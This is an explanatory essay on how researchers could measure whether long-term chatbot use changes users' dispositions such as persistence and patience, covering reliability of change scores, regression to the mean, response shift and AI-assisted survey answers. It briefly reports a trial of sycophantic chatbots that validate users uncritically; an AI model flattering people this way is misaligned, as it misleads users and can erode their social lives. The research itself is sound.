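# Measuring long-run changes in users' dispositions caused by conversational AI

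## What it means for a chatbot to change a person's dispositions

Conversational AI is software, built on a language model, that people talk to in ordinary language. It includes general assistants like ChatGPT and companions like Replika. A disposition (psychologists also say "trait") is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way across many situations. Examples include patience, empathy and the habit of checking an argument before accepting it. People who talk to chatbots for months or years may change in these respects. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list cognitive, developmental and emotional changes in users among the risks that may not surface in a short interaction but can have lasting effects. Finding out whether such changes happen requires good measurement, a way to trace causes and a clear claim to test, since even a single case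 could give rise to many different claims.

Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper at a small building firm, has used a chatbot every working day for two years. When an account did not balance, she used to work on it for about forty minutes before asking anyone. Now she gives up after ten. Her brother thinks she gives up on the crossword sooner too, though he isn't sure. Ruth believes the chatbot has made her less persistent. She may be right, but "gives up sooner" describes only her behavior, and several quite different changes could explain it.

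### What could have changed in Ruth

The claim about Ruth's disposition is the most demanding. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook chapter, describes traits as dimensions on which people differ and which are stable over time and across situations. If Ruth has become less persistent in this sense, she should also give up sooner on tasks where no chatbot could help her, such as assembling a wardrobe, and she should still be doing so next spring.

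Ruth may instead be in a temporary state, such as tiredness. A state is how a person thinks, feels or acts at one moment, and it can have the same content as a trait. According to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a state is briefer than a trait, and researchers have taken "brief" to mean anything from the current moment to the past week. In *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, Zuin and Donadel (2026) asked Italian students about critical thinking, as a disposition, and decision fatigue, the depleted state that follows a long run of decisions. Fatigue did not by itself predict how often students used AI output without changing it. In several tasks it altered the link between critical thinking and this passive use, though the strength of the evidence depended on how they corrected for running many tests. They interpret this to mean that tired students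 still have the disposition but fail to act on it. Ruth could be in that position for a long time. If her firm has taken on twice the work since she began using the chatbot, she may be short of patience most days for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Ruth may also have lost a skill. Someone who has forgotten how to trace an error through a ledger runs out of things to try and stops. Zuin and Donadel draw on an older account that divides a disposition into inclination, sensitivity to the occasions that call for it, and ability. On that account, losing a skill is losing part of a disposition. For measurement, it is more convenient to define a disposition narrowly as a tendency and a skill as a capacity, because the two need different tests. A researcher could give Ruth long, dull problems that she can certainly still solve. If she finishes them as she used to, her trouble is probably a lack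 of skill.

An attitude towards AI is different again, because it is an evaluation of one particular thing. Ruth may have come to think that checking for errors by hand is a waste of a person's time. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's apparent personality affects users' decisions, used separate questionnaires for dispositional empathy and attitude towards AI. A person's score for attitude towards AI could change a lot without any change in their empathy score.

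A chatbot may also change where Ruth goes for help. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial of chatbots that validate their users uncritically, in which researchers measured each week how much participants preferred AI to humans for personal advice. Preferring one source of help is different from seeking help sooner, since Ruth could switch from asking a colleague to asking a chatbot and still work just as long before asking either. Frequent asking alone does not amount to dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, defines reliance as the choice to hand over a task or a judgement, and reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm.

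Ruth may simply be behaving sensibly, which is the possibility most easily mistaken for a change of character. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives the rule that carrying on is worthwhile while the expected improvement from another unit of work is worth more than the effort it takes. Suppose a balanced account is worth an hour of Ruth's time, and ten more minutes of work give her a 30% chance of balancing it. With no other help, carrying on gains her 18 minutes on average and takes 10, so she should carry on. Now add a chatbot that reliably finds such errors in two minutes. If she asks at once, she comes out 58 minutes ahead. If she tries for ten minutes first and asks only when that fails, she comes out about 49 minutes ahead. She therefore stops sooner with the chatbot, even though she is still following the same rule.

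Ruth may even feel the difference. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that the sense of mental effort reflects the value of the next-best use of one's mind. If so, a ledger should feel harder when there is something better to do. Philosophers and psychologists dispute this, and *When do we experience effort?* presents two objections to accounts of this type that it claims are decisive. But the dispute is about what effort feels like, so the arithmetic about Ruth holds either way. To find out whether she has merely adapted, someone would have to take the chatbot away, make sure she knows it is gone, and give her time to get used to its absence. If the forty minutes come back, the chatbot had not changed her disposition.

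### Traits as distributions of states

To show that a tendency has changed, researchers must first measure what it was. To do this, Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, has people carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day on a scale from 1 to 7. The method came out of an old debate in psychology over whether people have stable traits. Sceptics doubted that traits describe much, because the same person talks freely at a party and barely speaks in a seminar.

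The results partly supported both camps. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Earlier studies comparing the same people in two situations had found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. (A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps the same place relative to the others, and 0 means that a person's place in one situation doesn't predict their place in the other.) But people's averages over one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages over another. Fleeson concluded that a personality is best thought of as a distribution of behaviours, with a wide range and an average that changes very little.

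On this view, one can measure a change in disposition by counting. Suppose Ruth rated her own persistence twenty times in the month before she started using the chatbot, and twenty times in a month two years later. The table shows how many times she chose each rating.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
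| Two years later | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4.0 |

Her average fell by a full point, but no single rating could have revealed the drop. She gave herself a 3 three times in the first month and four times in the second, so an observer who saw only a 3 would learn almost nothing about which month it was. Within each month, her ratings have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 1.3 points. If we take one rating from each month, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from ordinary ups and downs alone, which is enough to hide a one-point drop. For the difference between two averages of twenty ratings, the standard deviation is only about 0.4 points, provided the ratings are independent of each other.

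Averages can also mislead. If ten of Ruth's twenty ratings in the later month came from her desk with the chatbot open and averaged 3, and the other ten came from elsewhere and averaged 5, the overall average would still be 4.0. But she would be as persistent as ever away from her desk, and only the share of her day spent next to fast help would have changed. A fair comparison needs ratings from the same kinds of situation both times. It also needs to include the spread of the ratings, because Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how variable they are. Ruth could keep an average of 5 but become erratic, dogged one day and hopeless the next, and a study that compared only averages would not detect the change.

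Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, later gave traits two parts, a distribution that describes how a person acts and a set of social and cognitive mechanisms that explain why. That distinction deals with the awkward case of Ruth's doubled workload. Her distribution would shift under the extra work and shift back when the firm hired a second bookkeeper. The further worry about chatbots is that Ruth now responds differently to the same problem in the same circumstances.

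*Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* notes that psychologists still debate what averaged states capture, but reports wide support for the idea that they align closely with ordinary trait questionnaires. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* cites initial evidence, for resilience and mindfulness, that changes in states can precede changes in traits. Tracking states over months is feasible. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) collected weekly ratings of personality states from 679 people during a three-month digital programme. However, those people had signed up to change. Ruth never set out to become less persistent, so two years of short attempts at hard problems may not settle into a trait in the same way.

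### The claim as an argument

With the distinctions in place, "this chatbot made Ruth less persistent" becomes an argument with five premises.

1. **Her score really changed.** This fails if the two scores differ only through measurement error, or because Ruth now judges herself by a stricter standard.
2. **What changed is her disposition.** This fails if the score fell because she was tired, had lost a skill or had adapted sensibly to faster help.
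3. **Her exposure is known**, meaning how much she used the chatbot, for what purpose, and what kind of chatbot it was. This fails if "daily use" is all anyone recorded, since those words cover both a minute of spell-checking and an evening of confiding.
4. **The exposure caused the change.** This fails if a promotion brought her both the chatbot and the impatience, or if she lost patience first and took up the chatbot as a result.
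5. **The change lasts and transfers**, which is to say that it also appears where the chatbot is absent. This fails if her old persistence returns after a fortnight without the chatbot, or if her brother is wrong about the crossword.

The premises fail in different ways. The claim about Ruth could still be true if nobody knows how much she used the chatbot, but it would lack support. If the change vanishes within a fortnight, the chatbot may well have affected her, but the effect was not a change of disposition. Evidence for one premise also does little to support the others. For example, a perfect record of her conversations would not show what caused the change.

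### How studies put the claim to the test

One of the two main designs is the panel study, in which researchers question the same people in two or more rounds, called waves, without assigning them to different conditions. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* used this design to follow more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. A panel study can run long enough to detect slow change, but participants choose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever influences that choice may also influence the outcome.

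A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The control group gets no treatment or a weaker version of it. Trials can also survey people in several waves. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI for either fourteen days or one, and surveyed them before, during and two weeks after.

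In an experiment similar to Ruth's case, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave one group an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, took it away, and counted how many of the next three problems people skipped. The AI group skipped 20% on average and the control group 11%. The effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here the difference is 0.09 and the standard deviation, pooled over both groups, is about 0.33, so d is 0.27. If scores had a bell-shaped distribution, a d of 0.27 would mean that the average member of the higher-scoring group scored above about 61% of the other group.

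Any such figure is uncertain because chance affects who lands in which group. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. Liu and colleagues' interval ran from 0.04 to 0.51, so their data fit a trivial effect about as well as a sizeable one. When they repeated the experiment with more people and better controls, d was 0.10 and the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.26. This interval includes zero, so the second result alone does not establish that skipping increased.

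### Why the question arises now

ChatGPT came out in 2022, and many people have now used chatbots for several years. Zuin and Donadel cite research in which roughly 70% to 90% of students report using generative AI for their studies, and 332 of the 383 students in their own sample had used it in the previous three months.

Research on how this affects people has also grown quickly, but most of it has measured outcomes other than dispositions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews the few earlier studies that followed users over time. Some were very small (one followed 28 new Replika users for twelve weeks), and they measured outcomes such as attachment to the chatbot, satisfaction with it and loneliness. Larger studies have measured similar outcomes. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed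 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and looked at well-being and loneliness. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, report that studies of problematic AI use have proliferated without a common framework. Yan's review covers 51 publications, 22 of which report first-hand evidence on users. It rates none of the 22 as strong evidence about causes.

These outcomes matter, but they are poor proxies for dispositions. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, note that self-reported loneliness can miss a slow erosion of social skills, because a person who sees less of other people may not feel lonely in the short term. Some studies are exceptions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a lasting effect on something closer to character. Liu and colleagues measured people's persistence,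 but their sessions took about a quarter of an hour and they tested people immediately afterwards. Their results don't show whether the effect would build up or fade with prolonged daily use, which we would need to know to assess Ruth's case.

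## Telling real change from measurement error

Suppose Ruth scored 58 on a persistence questionnaire shortly before she got the chatbot and 50 two years later. The population average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so she has gone from clearly above average to average. This drop is weaker support than it looks for the first premise of the claim about her, that her score really changed. On a questionnaire of ordinary quality, about one in seven people who hadn't changed at all would still score at least 8 points higher or lower the second time.

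### Why an unchanged person gets two different scores

Psychologists usually treat an observed score as a true score plus an error. The true score is what Ruth would average if she could answer the questionnaire over and over without remembering it. The error is whatever makes one sitting differ from that average: she misreads a question, or wavers between "agree" and "slightly agree" and picks one on a whim. Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, gives the formula for the typical size of the error, which psychologists call the standard error of measurement:

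standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.85, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √(1 − 0.85), or about 3.9 points.

What counts as error depends on how researchers estimate reliability. Some check how well the questions agree with each other in one sitting. If Ruth slept badly and marks herself down on every question, her answers still agree, so the effect of her bad night is mistaken for a real difference. Others give the questionnaire twice, a couple of weeks apart, so that the effect of the bad night counts as error. The second method is better for dispositions, as long as the gap is too short for anyone's persistence to change. Estimates also depend on how reliability is defined,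 which changed the pooled figure by about 0.07 in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an audit of 889 datasets.

### The reliability of a difference

Subtracting one score from another makes the problem worse. Each score brings its own error, while most of the true score is common to both and cancels out. If the scores have the same standard deviation and the same reliability both times, and the errors are independent, then:

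reliability of the change = (reliability − retest correlation) / (1 − retest correlation)

The retest correlation is the correlation between people's scores at the two waves. If it is 0.70 over Ruth's two years, the reliability of the change is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.50, which means that about half the variation in measured change is error. A questionnaire can therefore separate persistent people from others quite well but be much worse at separating those who changed a lot from those who changed little. The result is also sensitive to the questionnaire's reliability. If that were 0.78 instead of 0.85, a difference no bigger than the one in the audit, the reliability of the change would drop to 0.27.

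Change is hardest to measure reliably in stable dispositions. If people's true scores at the two waves correlated at 0.95, the retest correlation would be about 0.81 and the reliability of the change score would be only 0.22. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, points out that careful studies tend to meet these conditions, because they use well-made, stable instruments on people whose true change is modest. If chatbots affect character slowly, the true change between waves would be modest too.

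Some psychologists have concluded from this formula that researchers should give up on difference scores. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, reply that difference scores are least reliable when the standard deviations are equal, as the formula assumes. An influence that affects some people strongly and others hardly at all will usually spread the scores out. If the standard deviation rose from 10 to 15 in the example, with everything else the same, the reliability of the change would rise to 0.58, which is still too low to say much about Ruth.

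Their other reply matters more for chatbot research. *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* accepts the psychologist Linda Collins's point that if everyone changes by the same amount, the reliability of the change is zero, however precise the measurement. This is because reliability depends on differences between people in how much they changed. Low reliability therefore makes it hard to find out which users changed, or why some changed more than others, but it doesn't prevent researchers from finding out whether users changed on average.

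### How far one person has to move, and how far a group

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a rule for deciding whether an individual therapy patient had changed by more than measurement error could explain. Their reliable change index divides the change in the patient's score by the standard error of the difference, which is √2 times the standard error of measurement. They count the change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because measurement error alone would produce such a result only 5% of the time.

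For Ruth's questionnaire, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.87, or about 5.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 10.7 points. Ruth's drop of 8 is below the threshold, but that doesn't show that she stayed the same. Blampied calls people in this position "indeterminate". The index misses most moderate changes. Someone whose persistence truly fell by 5 points would have only about a 15% chance of showing a reliable decline. The index would also falsely show a reliable decline in about 25,000 of every million chatbot users who had not changed.

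A comparison group shows how many false alarms to expect in practice. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, and scored how well they did. Among those who got no feedback, 4.5% crossed the threshold in either direction, close to the 5% expected from error alone. Among those who got personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved reliably. The experiment shows the index working as intended, but it measured a skill within one session, so it is not evidence about dispositions.

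Researchers also have to use the right reliability estimate. If they use the two-year retest correlation of 0.70 in the formula instead of 0.85, they treat all real change over the two years as error, and the threshold rises to 15.2 points. McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, notes that researchers have repeatedly found the index insufficient or invalid for some uses.

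A group's average change can be much smaller than an individual's and still be distinguishable from measurement error, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. In the running example, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. For the average change of 400 people, the standard error is 7.7 / √400, or about 0.39 points, so an average drop of 0.8 points can be distinguished from no change. If the study also has 400 people in a control group, the two averages need to differ by about 1.1 points. Such a study could show that chatbot users had lost a point or two of persistence on average, even if it couldn't identify any individual user who had.

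A large sample helps only with errors that push different people's scores in different directions. If something other than the disposition pushes most people's scores the same way, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

### Regression to the mean

People who get an extreme score on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, because a very high or low score is usually partly luck, which is unlikely to recur. When the standard deviation is the same at both waves, the expected distance from the average at the second wave is the first distance times the retest correlation. With a retest correlation of 0.70, we should expect people who scored 1.5 standard deviations above average to score 1.05 above it next time. On Ruth's questionnaire, that would be a drop from 65 to 60.5, even if the chatbot had no effect.

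About half of that fall is measurement error, because with a reliability of 0.85, people who score 1.5 have true scores that average 1.275. The rest, from 1.275 to 1.05, is real change, because people who are unusually persistent this year tend to be somewhat less so two years later, while others become more so. A researcher who recruited very persistent people to test whether chatbots reduce persistence would therefore find a decline of 0.45 standard deviations even if chatbots had no effect, which is larger than either of the effects Liu and colleagues found in their experiments on persistence.

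Researchers often recruit people at an extreme without intending to. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that people usually seek medical treatment when their symptoms are particularly severe, so they tend to get better whatever the treatment. Similarly, people may well turn to a companion chatbot when they are loneliest. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) enrolled 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety and had no comparison group. After two weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by 0.32 standard deviations, and the model predicted a fall of 0.84 for people who started with a high score. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory, since regression to the mean would also produce larger falls from higher starting points.

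The pattern is even clearer in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025), which followed school pupils who used a wellness app with a chatbot. After three months, distress had not fallen significantly among the 85 pupils who answered again, but it had among the 42 of them who started with high distress. The app may have helped those 42, but we would expect the most distressed pupils to score lower the next time even without it, and the study had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

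The same problem arises when researchers ask which users changed most. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* shows why first scores and gains correlate negatively even when noise alone links them. In the running example, the correlation would be about −0.39. We therefore couldn't conclude anything about chatbots just from finding that the most patient users lost the most patience.

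The best protection against regression to the mean is a randomized control group from the same pool, because it will regress just as much. Researchers can also measure people again before they start using the chatbot, as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests for trials of pain treatments. They can then select people on the first score and use the second as the baseline. This removes the half of the fall that comes from measurement error, but people will still drift back towards the average over the following two years.

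### Measurement invariance

So far the questionnaire has measured the same thing in the same way both times. To check this, researchers model each answer separately:

answer = intercept + loading × disposition + error

A question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the disposition, and its intercept is the part of the answer that stays the same whatever the person's disposition. Measurement invariance holds if the loadings and intercepts are the same at each wave and in each group. Researchers test it in three steps.

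The questions must first have the same structure at both waves, meaning that the answers group together in the same way. Suppose that answers to five questions about patience were all correlated at the first wave, but after two years of chatbot use, someone can be patient with people and impatient with machines, or the reverse. The average of the five answers then measures one disposition at the first wave and mixes two at the second, so comparing the averages makes little sense.

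Next, the loadings must be equal across waves. Answers to "I keep trying when a task is hard" may depend strongly on persistence when people have no help, and less when help is easy to get. Suppose the intercept is 1 and everyone's persistence is 5 at both waves, but the loading falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The average answer drops from 5 to 4, though nobody has become less persistent. Unequal loadings also distort the size of real changes, because a one-point difference in persistence shifts the answer by 0.8 points at the first wave but only 0.6 at the second.

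Finally, the intercepts must be equal. Chatbot users may seldom have to wait any more, and so agree less often with "I can wait a long time for an answer without getting annoyed", however patient they are. If this lowers the answer to that one question by half a point, the average of a five-question scale falls by 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, that is a d of 0.10, as large as the effect in Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment.

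To run the tests, researchers make the model's loadings equal across waves, then its intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits the data at each step. They commonly reject a step if the comparative fit index falls by more than 0.01. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* tested a questionnaire on traits such as lack of guilt and lack of concern for others, with more than 700 adolescents at each of two waves. Making the loadings equal lowered the index by 0.002, within the limit, but making the intercepts equal lowered it by a further 0.051. A change in the average score between those waves could therefore come partly or wholly from a change in how adolescents answered the questions, rather than in the traits themselves.

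A study that fails the last step can still be useful. *Psychological and Behavioral Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging* also found unequal intercepts, so it tested how the measures predicted each other over time and made no claims about average change. A chatbot study could likewise test whether heavier users changed more than lighter ones, but that comparison is valid only if the intercepts shifted equally for both groups. In the example of the question about waiting, they would shift more for heavy users, so researchers need to test invariance between levels of use as well as between waves.

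A study with two waves can detect a shift of this kind if researchers keep the answers to each question. The study of callous-unemotional traits detected one this way. Mohiyeddini argues that two waves are not enough, which is true if researchers keep only the total scores. The tests can't detect a shift that lowers all the answers together, which will appear in the model as a change in the disposition.

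### Response shift

People can also change the standard by which they judge themselves. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes how, in 1979, Howard and colleagues were puzzled by the results of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had done them good. The researchers suggested that it had changed participants' idea of what counts as very dogmatic, and called this a response shift.

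Suppose someone has spent two years getting instant, attentive replies from a chatbot. Asked whether "people understand me", he thinks of his sister, who answers messages after a day and forgets what he told her last week. She has always done that, but he used to agree with the statement and now disagrees because he is comparing her with the chatbot. His rating for "I am patient" could rise or fall. He may notice how much a two-minute wait annoys him and rate himself lower. Or he may come to regard two minutes as a long wait and rate himself as more patient than before for sitting through it, even though he is less patient.

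*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes this change of standard, called recalibration, from two other kinds of response shift. In reprioritisation, a person changes how much weight they give to each part of a concept. For example, "understanding" might come to depend more on quick replies and less on a shared past. In reconceptualisation, the concept itself changes, so being "patient" might come to mean being willing to rephrase a question five times.

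There is some precedent for conversation having this effect. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration made depression after treatment look worse than it was, and more so after psychotherapy than after medication. If talking to a chatbot does something similar, random assignment will not remove the problem. Both groups regress to the mean, but only the chatbot group gets two years of attentive replies, so only that group changes its standard. In a study of 320 adolescents, recalibration instead made depression scores too low, so we can't assume the direction of the bias and correct for it.

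For a question like "people understand me", the new standard may also be a finding. A man who now expects more from his sister has changed in a way that could matter to both of them, though this is different from being understood less.

### Remedies for a shifting standard

Howard and colleagues' remedy was the retrospective pre-test. After the course, participants also rated how dogmatic they had been before it, so that both ratings would use the same standard. Suppose Ruth rated her persistence at 5 out of 7 two years ago and rates it at 4 now. If she also gives her former self a 4 today, a stricter standard could explain the entire drop. But the method depends on memory. Ruth already believes that the chatbot has made her less persistent, so she may remember herself as more persistent than she was.

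Anchoring vignettes can detect changes in people's standards without asking about the past. At each wave, everyone rates the same short descriptions of fictional people, such as how patient a man is if he tries for half an hour to mend a lamp before phoning a friend. If people's ratings of the man drop over time, their standard has become stricter, and researchers can adjust the self-ratings accordingly. This assumes that people judge him by the standard they apply to themselves. *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, which deals with health research, adds that ratings may change for irrelevant reasons if a vignette lies outside people's experience, and that the method needs most of the sample to shift in the same direction. Statistical models for response shift also need this, and they assume that only a minority of the questions are affected. A general change in what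 people mean by "patient" would violate that assumption.

Behavioural tasks don't rely on people judging themselves. Researchers can time how long people work on a puzzle, for example, and the unit of measurement stays the same over time. But tasks that work well in experiments are often poor at telling people apart. *The reliability paradox* explains that experimenters have favoured tasks on which everyone reacts in much the same way, since these give the most robust effects. Low variation between people makes a task less reliable, and by the formula for change, its scores for individual change are then very unreliable. This is less of a problem when comparing the averages of two randomised groups. A task and a questionnaire may also measure different things. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how much empathy they expressed in conversation.

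Researchers can also ask people who know the user. Jacobson and Truax mention that one proposed test of whether therapy worked is whether peers and significant others can recognise the change. Ruth's brother has his own standard for persistence, and her use of a chatbot at work gives him little reason to revise it, unless he has started using chatbots himself. But he sees her do crosswords and never sees her work on the ledger. His ratings could also be biased, since he may have heard her theory about the chatbot and, if she chose him as her informant, is probably fond of her. Averaging ratings from several informants improves reliability. If two people's ratings of Ruth's persistence typically correlate at 0.40, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.57 and the average of four has a reliability of 0.73. Informants should not be told how much she uses the chatbot, though that may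 be hard to arrange in a family.

If a study has room for only two measures besides the questionnaire, a task and ratings from people who know the participant are a good choice, because their weaknesses are mostly different. If Ruth's own ratings fall while her times on the puzzle and her colleagues' ratings don't change, it becomes more likely that she is rating herself by a new standard than that her disposition has changed.

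### Practice, and the effect of being studied

People often do better on a test the second time because they remember the items or have learned how such tests work. In a chatbot study, this could hide a decline. If practice raises scores on a reasoning test by 3 points and two years of chatbot use lowers them by 3, the average score will not change.

Researchers can use a control group to measure the practice effect. In *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia*, the researchers subtracted the control group's average gain when they calculated reliable change on a test of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. On a scale like Ruth's, a 12-point gain would seem reliable, but if the controls gained 3 points from practice alone, the corrected gain is 9, which is below the threshold. The correction assumes that everyone benefits equally from practice, which might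 not be true here if, say, heavy chatbot users remember less of the first test. Using different items at each wave reduces the problem, provided the versions are equally hard.

Being studied can also change people's answers. Someone who has to report every week how patient she was may start to notice her impatience, and then either rate herself lower or try to improve. A control group that fills in the same surveys accounts for this effect, but not for the effect of participants knowing which group they are in. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial knew that they were going without AI, and anyone who had read that chatbots make people lonely or lazy could guess what the researchers expected to find. Researchers can reduce these effects by mixing the important questions with others and saying little about the hypothesis. They can also survey some participants only at the end, and check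 whether their answers differ from those of participants surveyed throughout.

### Answers written with the help of AI

Many studies of chatbot users recruit online, where participants can ask a chatbot to fill in the survey. The best evidence on how often they do comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, and this share did not detectably rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate of AI use for these workers may be higher, because most also used other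 AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe.

AI-assisted survey answers can be far more common on some platforms than on others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI for at least one written answer, but they could not confirm individual cases.

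Researchers disagree more about AI agents, which complete surveys without a human. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and found that agents made up 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the study with the low figures and built the detector it used. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

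Even a low rate of AI-assisted answers deserves attention in this field, because the error rises with exposure. Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation of daily ChatGPT use. Suppose chatbots' answers score one standard deviation higher on patience than people's. If 1% of light users and 2% of heavy users let a chatbot answer, the difference between the groups is off by 0.01 standard deviations, which hardly matters. If the shares are 10% and 20%, it is off by 0.10, and heavy users look more patient than they are.

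Screening written answers is not enough, because about half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Asking people not to use AI is easy, and Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked, but this is weak evidence that asking works because there were so few cases on Prolific to begin with. In a study with several waves, researchers can also look for people whose style of answering changes abruptly. Someone who answered for himself at the first wave and let a chatbot answer at the second could cross the threshold for reliable change without having changed.

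## Measuring patience and persistence

Someone who worries that chatbots make people impatient could mean that users become less willing to wait for a larger reward, less able to stay calm with slow or difficult people, or quicker to give up on a hard task. One of these can change without the others. For example, a bookkeeper who now gives up on a difficult ledger after ten minutes may still be saving for a holiday three years away, and may still cheerfully explain the expenses form to the same client every month.

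### Waiting for a larger reward

A reward usually loses value to people the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and often describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The discount rate, k, is higher in more impatient people. If k is 0.02, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100 / 1.6, or 62.5 dollars, now. If k is 0.03, it is worth 100 / 1.9, or about 52.6 dollars. If both were offered 55 dollars now or 100 dollars in 30 days, a person with a k of 0.02 would wait and a person with a k of 0.03 would take the 55 dollars.

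Researchers estimate k from a series of such choices, such as the 27 in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. One question in the Spanish version used in *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards* offers 55 euros today or 75 euros in 61 days. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a k of (75/55 − 1) / 61, or about 0.006. Taking the 55 euros suggests a higher k and waiting suggests a lower one. The other questions narrow the range.

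Researchers have to ask about the same amounts and delays at every wave, because a hyperbolic discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. A person with a discount rate k of 0.02 per day prefers 70 dollars today to 100 dollars in 30 days. If both payments are moved back by 60 days at the second wave, the 70 dollars are worth 31.8 dollars to her now and the 100 dollars are worth 35.7, so she prefers to wait and looks more patient only because the questions changed.

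People's k is fairly stable. In *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (2023), 680 people answered the questionnaire about every three months for two years. The correlations between rounds ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, and the average k hardly changed. Other estimates are lower. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) reports 0.67 across 30 publications. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, a phone-based study of 97 people, found 0.51. People who answer the same 27 questions every quarter may remember some of their choices, which could partly explain the higher correlations in the first study.

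The retest correlation affects how small a change a study can detect. Suppose researchers compare 400 chatbot users with 400 controls. The average changes in the two groups need to differ by about 0.08 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance if the retest correlation is 0.83, and by about 0.14 if it is 0.51.

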